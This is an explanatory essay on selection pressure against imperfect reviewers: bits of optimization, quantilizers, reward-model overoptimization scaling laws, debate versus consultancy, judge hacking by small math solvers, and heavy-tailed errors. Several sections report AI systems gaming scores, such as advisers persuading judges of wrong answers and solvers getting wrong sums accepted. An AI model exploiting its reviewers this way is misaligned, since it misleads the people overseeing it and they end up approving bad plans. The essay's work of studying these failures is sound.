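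This version has serious problems. If plan C's mark rises from 7 to 10, its share of the total grows to 2/3 and its bits *fall* to 0.58. The result also depends on the worst plan anyone can imagine, even if the AI would never write it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* states that adding such a plan can make the measure arbitrarily low, but in this example the measure rises. With an imaginary plan marked at minus one million, the other plans all look about equally good, and plan C gets 2 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's definition.

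The post also examines a proposal by John Wentworth, which turns scores into probabilities by giving each outcome a weight of 2 to the power of its score. Raising the expected score is then equivalent to shortening the average message needed to describe the outcome, in a code built from those probabilities. The equivalence is exact, but each bit is just one unit of score, so the number of bits depends on the marking scale. Moving from 6 to 7 out of 10 counts as one bit, while the same improvement marked out of 100, from 60 to 70, counts as ten.

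This search is difficult because, mathematically, only shifted and rescaled versions of the expected score have all five properties one might want in a measure: it changes smoothly, does not depend on the scale or zero point of the scores, is zero when the average score stays the same, rises whenever the average score rises, and is an average over outcomes.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the last requirement. It measures optimization by the smallest KL divergence from the default that would produce an average score at least as high as the planner's, so changes that didn't help raise the score don't count. Garrabrant's formula puts the two distributions in the opposite order from the one used for best-of-n. In the best-of-n order, with percentile ranks as scores, best-of-64 exceeds this minimum by less than a thousandth of a nat. The quantilizer with q = 1/64 has a divergence of 4.16 nats,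 though 3.85 would be enough for the same average rank. Leaving out the excess may be a mistake when measuring pressure on a reviewer, since the excess can also lead the planner to unfamiliar plans.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short message?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a way for an AI to pursue a goal without optimizing too hard. One objection is that picking at random from the top fraction q of options adds no real protection, because a quantilizer with q = 1/2ᵏ does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its plan in k bits. If so, limiting the AI's selection would be no better than limiting the length of its messages, which the institute had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

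Half of the argument shows that the quantilizer can match the optimizer. There are only about 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits, so if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, the best plan with a k-bit description has a probability of at least roughly 1/2ᵏ. A quantilizer whose top slice has no more probability than this plan picks either the plan itself or one that scores at least as well.

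The other half shows that the optimizer can match the quantilizer. A fixed random-number program can produce a numbered list of plans sampled from the base distribution. Roughly the first 2ᵏ entries will include a plan from the top 1/2ᵏ. The optimizer can specify that plan by its number, which takes about k bits. Both halves hold only up to a constant number of extra bits, such as those needed to describe the random-number program.

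When k is 6, naming a plan by its number is the same as best-of-64, because six bits can number 64 drafts. The assumption about short descriptions is much more doubtful. "Delete the old database tonight" is a very short plan, but the hospital's AI might write it less than once in a trillion drafts. An optimizer limited to short messages could choose it, but a quantilizer with q = 1/64 almost never would.

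The constant matters too. Even if it is only 20 bits, the argument matches a 6-bit quantilizer with a 26-bit optimizer, which can choose among 67 million plans. Adding 20 bits would hardly matter to a limit of thousands of bits, but 20 bits is more than any limit a hospital could reach by drafting plans.

Even where the equivalence holds, it covers the score and leaves out the risk. *When to use quantilization* gives the example of choosing a teacher at random from everyone above a performance threshold, and notes that this works best when the pool contains a fixed, finite amount of "counterfeit performance". Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 has a counterfeit mark, higher than that of any honest plan. The quantilizer with q = 1/64 picks a counterfeit 0.64% of the time. A perfect optimizer that can describe one picks it every time, for a mark that may be only slightly higher. (The quantilizer's safety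 theorem rests on this limit on how much likelier any plan can become.)

According to the same post, nobody has shown that the amount of counterfeit performance is bounded when the candidates are agents. If half of the AI's ordinary drafts exploit the reviewer's habits, choosing at random among the best drafts won't help much.

### Seven bits or thirty-three

How restrictive a cap is depends on how rare good plans are. If 1 plan in 100 is good, singling out the good ones takes log₂ 100, or about 7 bits. If 1 plan in 10 billion is good, it takes about 33. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued on LessWrong (*All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*) that the gap between the two is "not a clear qualitative difference". Anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can use that judgment to guide an optimizer, and Steinhardt would be surprised if the method reached 50 bits and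 then hit a fundamental obstacle.

Oliver Habryka asked how this would work if judging one plan took ten hours of thinking about its consequences. Finding a single good plan would then take 100 million evaluations, or roughly 100,000 years. That figure is too low for the case under discussion, where 1 plan in 10 billion is good and the search would take about 11 million years. Because bits are logarithmic, 33 bits is about five times as much as 7 but takes 100 million times as many drafts to reach by plain sampling.

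Steinhardt instead had in mind training a model to imitate the reviewer's judgments, then using reinforcement learning against that model. This method doesn't need a good plan at the start, because it can learn from comparisons between bad ones. In an earlier experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from people's judgments of which of two attempts looked more like one. Reviewers could also mark which part of a plan was wrong. Habryka agreed that richer feedback would help, but doubted that ranking alone would yield 33 bits in a reasonable time when each evaluation takes ten hours.

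The disagreement is largely about whether the search can get credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent decisions, and the AI gets each one right half the time. A perfect plan then has 100 bits, and the AI would need about 10³⁰ drafts to find one by drafting whole plans. If the reviewer can check each decision separately, the AI needs only two tries per decision on average, or 200 in all. Habryka's example of reversing a hash function is the opposite extreme. A hash function is a scrambling procedure designed so that a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other, so 33 bits of optimization takes billions of tries.

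Real plans fall in between. The hospital can test separately whether the new system reads the allergy notes, but some faults appear only when the parts run together. Steinhardt thought 33 bits was far too optimistic, and gave a 50% chance that the number needed was between 1,000 and 100,000. If so, plain sampling can't realistically find a useful plan, and any method that does find one must rely on partial credit or on a planner whose ordinary drafts are already good.

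Another commenter, JBlack, pointed out that as good plans become rarer, harmful ones make up a larger share of what the reviewer approves. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million, and every plan that isn't good is harmful. If 1 plan in 100 is good, the reviewer approves about 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. If only 1 in 10 billion is good, it approves about 10,000 harmful plans for every good one.

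Steinhardt replied that a fixed error rate would indeed limit the useful bits, so that an error rate of 1 in 128 would allow at most 7, but that reviewers can double-check and combine sources of information. JBlack answered that the checks aren't independent. Two reviewers who each miss one bad plan in a thousand would together miss one in a million if their mistakes were unrelated. If both work from a summary that leaves out the allergy notes, the second adds nothing on that point. (How much information someone has about a reviewer's preferences can also be measured in bits, but that is a different quantity from bits of optimization.)

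A cap can keep even a reviewer who never makes a mistake from choosing a good plan. The table gives the highest possible chance of getting a good plan under each of three limits that best-of-64 just meets.

| Limit | 1 plan in 100 is good | 1 plan in 10 billion is good |
|---|---|---|
| At most 64 drafts, best one wins | 47% | 6 in a billion |
| No plan becomes more than 64 times likelier | 64% | 6 in a billion |
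| KL divergence of at most 3.17 nats | 80% | 16% |

If good plans are fairly common, all three limits leave the hospital a reasonable chance of getting one. If they are extremely rare, the limits on drafts and on the density ratio rule them out almost completely. The KL limit doesn't rule them out, because KL divergence is an average. A planner can behave normally 84% of the time and produce a one-in-10-billion plan the other 16%, with a divergence of only 3.17 nats. Sampling could never find plans that rare, but reinforcement learning with partial credit might. To produce such a plan every time, the planner would need at least 23 nats.

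## How true value rises and falls as search increases

To find out how much search is too much, researchers have to run searches of many lengths and check the true value of what each one picks. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, using their "gold" reward model instead of human raters, and later work on overoptimization often starts from the curves they measured.

### The experiment

The task was to respond to many kinds of written instructions. The planner was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). It had already been trained on answers written by people. The gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier work on instruction-following.

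Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models on the rest. These proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, supplied the approval score.

The researchers then searched against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. They measured the gold score of the results on a scale where zero is the average score of unselected answers.

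The paper shows what best-of-n chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| Candidates (n) | Answer chosen | Approval score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
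| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer to the riddle is a sponge. The search found it by 10 candidates and dropped it by 30. At 30,000 candidates the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so its scores on riddles aren't perfectly reliable either. No smooth law could describe a single question like this one. Regularities appear only in averages over many questions, and any one plan can turn out much better or worse than the average.

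### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence in nats. For best-of-n, the average gold score R followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the first law, the gain αd grows steadily while the loss βd² starts small and grows faster, so the loss eventually wins. The researchers found both formulas by trying out different shapes on their data, and didn't derive them from a theory.

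The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), which is a KL divergence of α²/(4β²). Putting this d back into the law gives the height of the peak, α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.)

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 candidates.

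| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True value (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The curve is very flat near the top. The hospital gets 92% of the largest possible gain with 64 drafts and still gets 93% with 60,000. Under the law, whatever the coefficients are, a search that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence gets three quarters of the peak's gain, which here takes only 12 drafts.

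The exact peak of a flat curve is hard to locate. If an engineer estimated β at 0.16 when it was really 0.2, the predicted peak would move from 1,400 drafts to about 47,000. But drafting 47,000 plans would reduce the gain by only 6%. So if the law holds, a cap on candidates can be wrong by a large factor without much effect on average true value.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

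$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and its height is β times that d. Because the ratio α/β is in the exponent, a small error in it moves the peak a long way. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, again invented, the peak comes at 7.4 nats. With β = 0.4 it comes at 20.1. The decline is gentler, though. At four times the peak's KL divergence, reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its best gain, while best-of-n has lost all of it.

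The second law can't be right for very small searches, since its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this flaw, but those either predicted longer searches less well or needed an extra coefficient.

In practice, true value peaks at roughly 10 nats of KL divergence for reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization, according to OpenAI. This figure doesn't predict where best-of-n will peak, because the two methods use up KL divergence at very different rates.

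### A prediction tested up to 60,000 candidates

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results from searches of up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. They then ran searches of up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data, because they couldn't have adjusted the formula to suit the new results. For the reinforcement learning formula, they only checked that curves fitted to the early part of training extended to the later part.

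Extrapolating to sixty times as many candidates raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%, so the test provides little evidence about a search that reaches 50 nats. The KL values, unlike the candidate counts, are also slightly uncertain, because they come from the best-of-n formula, which gives only an upper bound.

The approval score was harder to predict than the gold score. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for it, and the ones they tried underestimated it for long searches. An engineer can read the approval score directly, so there is no need to predict it. But it keeps rising after true value has peaked, so it doesn't show when to stop searching.

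### Larger proxies, more data and larger planners

With larger proxies, β fell smoothly and the gold score reached a higher peak. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so only β changed. The coefficients that varied followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each tenfold increase in the proxy's size changed them by a similar amount. These trends made it possible to predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size.

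More training data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that threshold they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, the larger proxies didn't need much less data to start improving. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other results from inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup.

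The improvement came from new comparisons, since training on 8,000 different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while four passes over the same 2,000 left it unchanged. Weak evidence also suggested that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstood search equally well, whether their accuracy came from size or data. If that were also true of human reviewers, a hospital could test a reviewer on plans with known outcomes and use the results to estimate how much search the reviewer could withstand.

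Collecting fresh comparisons partway through should help too. Suppose developers divide a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages and train a new proxy before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

This moves the peak to k times the distance, or k² times the KL divergence, so two stages would allow four times as many nats before the peak. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

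A planner with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its approval score and gold score was nearly the same. A hospital that upgraded its AI might therefore be able to keep its old cap. But the comparison covers only two planners, and neither could work out how to mislead the proxy.

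### What the experiment leaves out

Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to include the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately. They advised caution in extrapolating their scaling laws, which might break down once models could do this. Models in 2026 are far more capable than a GPT-3 model, so the warning matters more now.

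The design also leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. In a forum discussion of the results, leogao, the paper's first author, suggested that most of the difficulty of giving an AI the right objective may lie in this gap. The experiment does cover the two other gaps leogao listed, which are that a reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers and that it captures its training labels imperfectly.

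Another limit is that the proxies and the gold model had the same GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues note that reward models are substantially correlated, so the results might not transfer to people. Two similar models may share errors, so a search that exploits those errors would look harmless in the experiment. Gao and colleagues saw similar curves in the WebGPT setting, and Farias (2026) fitted a scaling law to newer proxies and a gold model with 70 billion parameters in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

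Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting a penalty from the score as the planner moves away from its base distribution. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it added no true value at a given KL divergence. leogao was less confident in this finding than in the others because it depended heavily on the training settings.

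### The same curve without a reward model

Some training methods use pairs of preferred and rejected answers to adjust a language model directly, without a separate reward model, so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings for how far each model could move from its starting point.

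With no gold model available, the measure of true value was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Models with the loosest limits on KL divergence did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models overoptimized almost at once. The largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all under one of the three methods.

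Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n law with a constant added, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a rise followed by a fall more than they support either formula.

A win rate is a rougher measure than a gold score, because a summary slightly worse than the human one and a summary that is complete nonsense each count as one loss. For a hospital, the difference between those two would be the main concern. The setting also differs considerably from plan review, since no one drafts candidates for a reviewer to score. The results do show that overoptimization can occur without a separate scoring model. The training statistics were not much use as a warning, because how well a model ranked the preference pairs had little connection with its win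 rate.

### People as the measure of true value

In two earlier OpenAI projects, people judged the results of the search. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a test in which researchers optimized a series of models against a reward model, some lightly and some very hard, and asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse, and eventually labelers tended to prefer summaries less when the reward model scored them higher. One model had moved 250 nats from its starting point, a distance best-of-n could never reach. Because the models were trained with reinforcement learning, the test doesn't show at what point searching over more drafts would start to make the summaries worse.

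Labelers also judged the winners of the project's best-of-n searches, the largest of which reached 6.6 nats. One of the scores used to pick winners was ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Summary quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when the search used ROUGE than when it used a reward model trained on people's preferences. The same number of candidates can therefore be past the peak for one score but not for another.

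In WebGPT, people preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time, and best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues report no decline with up to 64 candidates. That fits Gao's curves, since 64 candidates amount to only about 3 nats.

In both projects, the search optimized an automatic score, and people's judgments were the standard of true value, but in the hospital a person gives the approval score. The projects' results would therefore indicate what to expect if the hospital trained a model on its reviewer's past marks and used that model to screen drafts, but not how often the reviewer would approve a bad plan.

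*Learning to summarize from human feedback* cites an earlier project whose models produced summaries that labelers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. In response, the later team gave its labelers detailed instructions and supervised them closely. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. In WebGPT, labelers checked an answer against references that the model had picked. Nakano and colleagues point out that this rewards a model for choosing convincing references even when they don't reflect the evidence fairly. A one-page summary of a plan has the same weakness when the planner writes it.

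### Arguments selected to persuade

The experiment closest to plan review used a reading test and comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). AI advisers were given a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers, and a judge who couldn't see the story had to choose between them. In *consultancy*, one adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. In *debate*, two advisers argued for opposite answers.

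The researchers used best-of-n to make the advisers more persuasive. The adviser wrote several versions of each argument, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, more candidates lowered the judge's accuracy in consultancy, because selection helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers, so advisers defending wrong answers had more room to improve.

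In debate, the same selection raised the judge's accuracy. The same cap on candidates would therefore prevent harm in consultancy but block an improvement in debate. Taking the majority of several votes by the judge also raised accuracy in debate, by about 4 percentage points, but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy.

With advisers that used best-of-16, human judges chose correctly 78% of the time in consultancy and 88% in debate, compared with 60% when they had no adviser. So even advisers selected for persuasiveness helped people on average. But because the human trials didn't vary the number of candidates, they don't show whether the 78% would have been higher with less selection.

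Like the hospital's reviewer, the judge in consultancy knows less than the adviser and sees only what the adviser presents. The human judges' most common mistake was failing to draw out key quotations that an adviser on the wrong side had not mentioned, much as the hospital's plan leaves out the allergy notes. The main difference is that the researchers told half of the advisers to defend a wrong answer, whereas a planner normally has no such instruction. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how harmful selection would be in an ordinary review, though it would be a better guide to a planner that has something to hide. The advisers could also support their arguments with quotations that software had checked against the story. Accuracy was lower without these quotations, and a hospital may have no equivalent check.

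A single adviser can also leave people less accurate than they were with no adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a study in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream scientific views, consultancy, the single-adviser format, reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while debate raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%. The study compares the two formats and not different amounts of search, so it doesn't show how true value changes as search increases. It does suggest that consultants don't help people on every subject as they did in the reading test.

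### When more search never helps

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured as a typical trend in best-of-n. But Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes theoretical work from 2025 by Khalaf and colleagues in which true value can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) likewise separates sets of problems where best-of-n exploits the score from sets where it doesn't.

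True value can also stay flat while the approval score rises. Wahi describes a system in which someone revised a model's instructions to raise a model judge's approval score. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning against model judges. Small Qwen models learned to solve school mathematics problems, and their only reward came from a larger model that read each solution without knowing the correct answer. The results for a solver with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps were as follows.

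| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

One accepted solution from a larger solver was correct until its last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. Across all 12 combinations of solver and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The training recipe was part of the reason. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the solver with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one still showed no clear gain.

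Whether true value rises at first also depends on how it is measured. These accuracy figures come from always choosing the solver's most likely next word. When words were sampled at random, as planners usually do to write several drafts, accuracy started lower, rose early in training in 11 of the 12 combinations, and then fell. In the four cases Wang checked, most of the rise came from the solver's most likely answers being sampled more often, and those answers were no better than before. An experimenter who looked only at sampled answers would have seen a hump like Gao's and could have concluded that training with the judge had improved the solver's mathematics.

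A judge that has to decide whether a mathematical solution looks right, with no answer key, is much like a reviewer with a one-page summary of a hospital plan, although the mathematics problem has a definite answer and the plan doesn't. Wang also measured the KL divergence at which solvers began to fool their judges, defined as the point where the share of wrong answers that pass has risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. This happened at 5 to 7 nats for the smallest solver and the 3-billion-parameter judge, and at 13.5 to 16 nats for the larger solver and the 7-billion-parameter judge, in the two runs with a measurement. A cap of 10 nats would have come too late for the first pair and would have stopped the second before it reached that point. Both the solver and the judge differ between the pairs, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Over all 12 combinations, however,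 the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less in the end.

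## Why errors in the approval score decide whether more candidates help

Best-of-64 applies the same selection pressure no matter who scores the plans, but its effect on true value depends on the reviewer's errors. How often very large errors occur, and whether they are more common on bad plans, matter more than the typical size of an error.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest-scoring of 64 plans is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so it scores about 3.3. Its true value is only about 1.7, because value and error are equally spread out and each makes up half of the score on average.

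More generally, let true values have a standard deviation of σ_V and errors one of σ_E, and let mₙ be the winner's expected lead in standard deviations. Then, on average,

$$\text{winner's score} = m_n\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}, \qquad \text{winner's true value} = m_n\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

Since mₙ always grows with n, adding plans never lowers the winner's true value, however bad the reviewer is. A worse reviewer only increases the number of plans needed to reach a given value. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the winner among 64 plans scores 7.4 and is worth 0.74, and reaching 1.7 would take roughly 8 million plans.

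This works because extreme values quickly become rare under a bell curve. A very high score is far more likely to come from a good plan with a lucky error than from a huge error alone. If plan value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 is about 72 billion times more likely to come from a plan worth 5 with an error of 5 than from a plan worth 0 with an error of 10.

### When huge errors are commoner than excellent plans

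If the true values stay the same but the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, extreme errors become far more common. This distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but about one error in 940 is above 10, compared with one in 10²³ under the bell curve. This reverses the odds for a score of 10. The worthless plan with an error of 10 is now about 20,000 times more likely than the plan worth 5 with an error of 5.

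| Candidates (n) | Winner's true value, bell-curve errors | Winner's true value, errors with frequent extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.16 |

In a small pool, the largest error is usually modest, so a good plan has a fair chance of getting the highest score. As the pool grows, its best plan improves slowly while the largest error grows quickly, and soon the plan with the largest error nearly always wins. Because the errors are independent of true value, that plan is no better on average than one picked at random. The average true value is about 1.0 for a plan that scores 3, 0.4 for one that scores 10, and 0.2 for one that scores 20.

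*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If a planner picks at random among plans that score above a threshold, the average true value of the chosen plan returns to that of an unselected plan as the threshold rises. The proof assumes that true value has a finite average and is independent of the error. It also assumes that a huge sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one huge error, and that extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors.

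The proof sorts the plans by true value. With a threshold of 25, for example, the groups are as follows:

- Plans worth less than −4 are rare, and they need an error above 29.
- Plans worth between −4 and 4 need an error of at least 21 to 29, depending on the plan. As the threshold rises, errors at the two ends of such a range become almost equally common, so the better plans in this group gain almost no advantage.
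- Plans worth between 4 and 21 need a high value and a large error at once, which is unlikely.
- Plans worth more than 21 hardly need an error, but they are much rarer than errors of that size.

Nearly all the winners are therefore ordinary plans, with good and bad ones in their usual proportions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if extreme errors are rare enough and still independent of true value, the winners' average true value instead rises without limit as candidates are added, as long as there is no limit to how good a plan can be.

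### What a KL penalty can't prevent

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty may not keep the planner to plans with reliable scores when extreme errors are frequent. Suppose the planner behaves normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces a plan that scores above 1,000. With the t-distributed errors above, such scores have a base probability of about one in a billion, yet the KL divergence is only 0.013 nats because the planner seldom produces them. The average score rises by about 1.5, whereas with bell-curve errors the same divergence could raise it by at most 0.23.

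The planner can raise the average score by the same 1.5 with even less KL divergence if it produces higher-scoring plans more rarely. For example, producing a plan that scores above a million one time in a million takes only about 0.00003 nats. This works for any *heavy-tailed* score, meaning one where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the probability of extreme true values falls faster than that, a tiny KL divergence can change the average true value only slightly.

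The theorem shows that such planners exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think a planner trained with a fixed penalty would more likely end up with a high score and a large divergence, in which case true value could still rise. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL divergence. Once the average score is high, a planner can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its ordinary answers get worse in exchange.

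A hospital reviewer who marks out of ten can't produce a heavy-tailed score, since no error can exceed ten points. Real reward models may not have heavy tails either. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores looked close to a bell curve. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. A planner that used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from its base distribution and gained less than 0.03 points.

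Gao and colleagues found that more search made results worse, which should never happen if the errors in such scores are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on which plan the reviewer is scoring.

### Errors that depend on the plan

A reviewer who is right on average about plans of every quality doesn't guarantee that more candidates will help. In a counterexample from the same paper, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer scores very good and very bad plans perfectly, but the scores for plans worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true value, and none are heavy-tailed.

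Plans that score at least 1, the top 37%, are worth 0.74 on average. Plans that score at least 3, the top 5%, are worth only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre plans with lucky marks. (The paper gives the eventual limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the better plans within the mediocre group need slightly less luck, and at extreme scores this small advantage decides almost everything.)

The hospital's reviewer has a worse problem, because the largest errors fall on bad plans, such as those that leave out the allergy notes.

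### Right answers against wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (October 2026) examines this dependence in a simple setting where every answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one. If the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, two comparisons determine what happens as n grows.

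| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises steadily |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then may recover |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls steadily |

The averages matter most in a small search and the spreads in a large one, because the highest of n scores is roughly the group's average plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). If correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, the two maximums meet at about

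$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct and w for wrong answers. This marks roughly where wrong answers catch up, which isn't exactly where accuracy peaks.

The paper's figures show how much the evaluator matters. When Pythia-12B answered competition mathematics problems, one reward model (RAMO) scored correct answers 1.9 points higher on average than wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1.92 for correct answers and 2.63 for wrong ones. The formula puts the crossing at about 38 candidates. Another reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored correct answers 1.5 points higher on average, with standard deviations of 1.52 and 1.58, which puts the crossing at about 10¹¹⁷ candidates. With the same planner and problems, a search of 1,000 candidates would be well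 past the crossing for RAMO but far short of it for the other model.

These illustrations are rough because the averages don't show differences between problems. The formula also doesn't account for how rare correct answers are, and with a weak planner, that rarity makes the crossing happen earlier.

Even when correct answers have the wider spread of scores, an imperfect evaluator makes progress slow. With a perfect evaluator, the search fails only if every draft is wrong. If 10% of drafts are correct, this happens 0.12% of the time with 64 drafts, and the chance shrinks exponentially as drafts are added. With an imperfect evaluator and bell-curve scores, the failure rate falls roughly as n to the power 1 − (σ_c/σ_w)², apart from factors that change more slowly, where n is the number of drafts and σ_c and σ_w are the spreads of scores for correct and wrong answers. If σ_c is 20% larger than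 σ_w, this term cuts failures by a factor of only 2.8 for every tenfold increase in drafts.

The researchers tested the theory on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, with 10,000 answers for each. The problems came from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, and six reward models scored the answers. The paper summarizes the scores for three sets of answers. Correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones in all 18 pairings of an answer set with a reward model, and wrong answers had a wider spread of scores in 16. About 71% of individual problems met the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as candidates are added.

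Even when the condition is met, accuracy may not fall at any practical n. With the smallest reward model, accuracy over all the problems rose from 32.6% with 32 candidates to 37.3% with 8,192, but on the subset where reward hacking occurred, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that drop.

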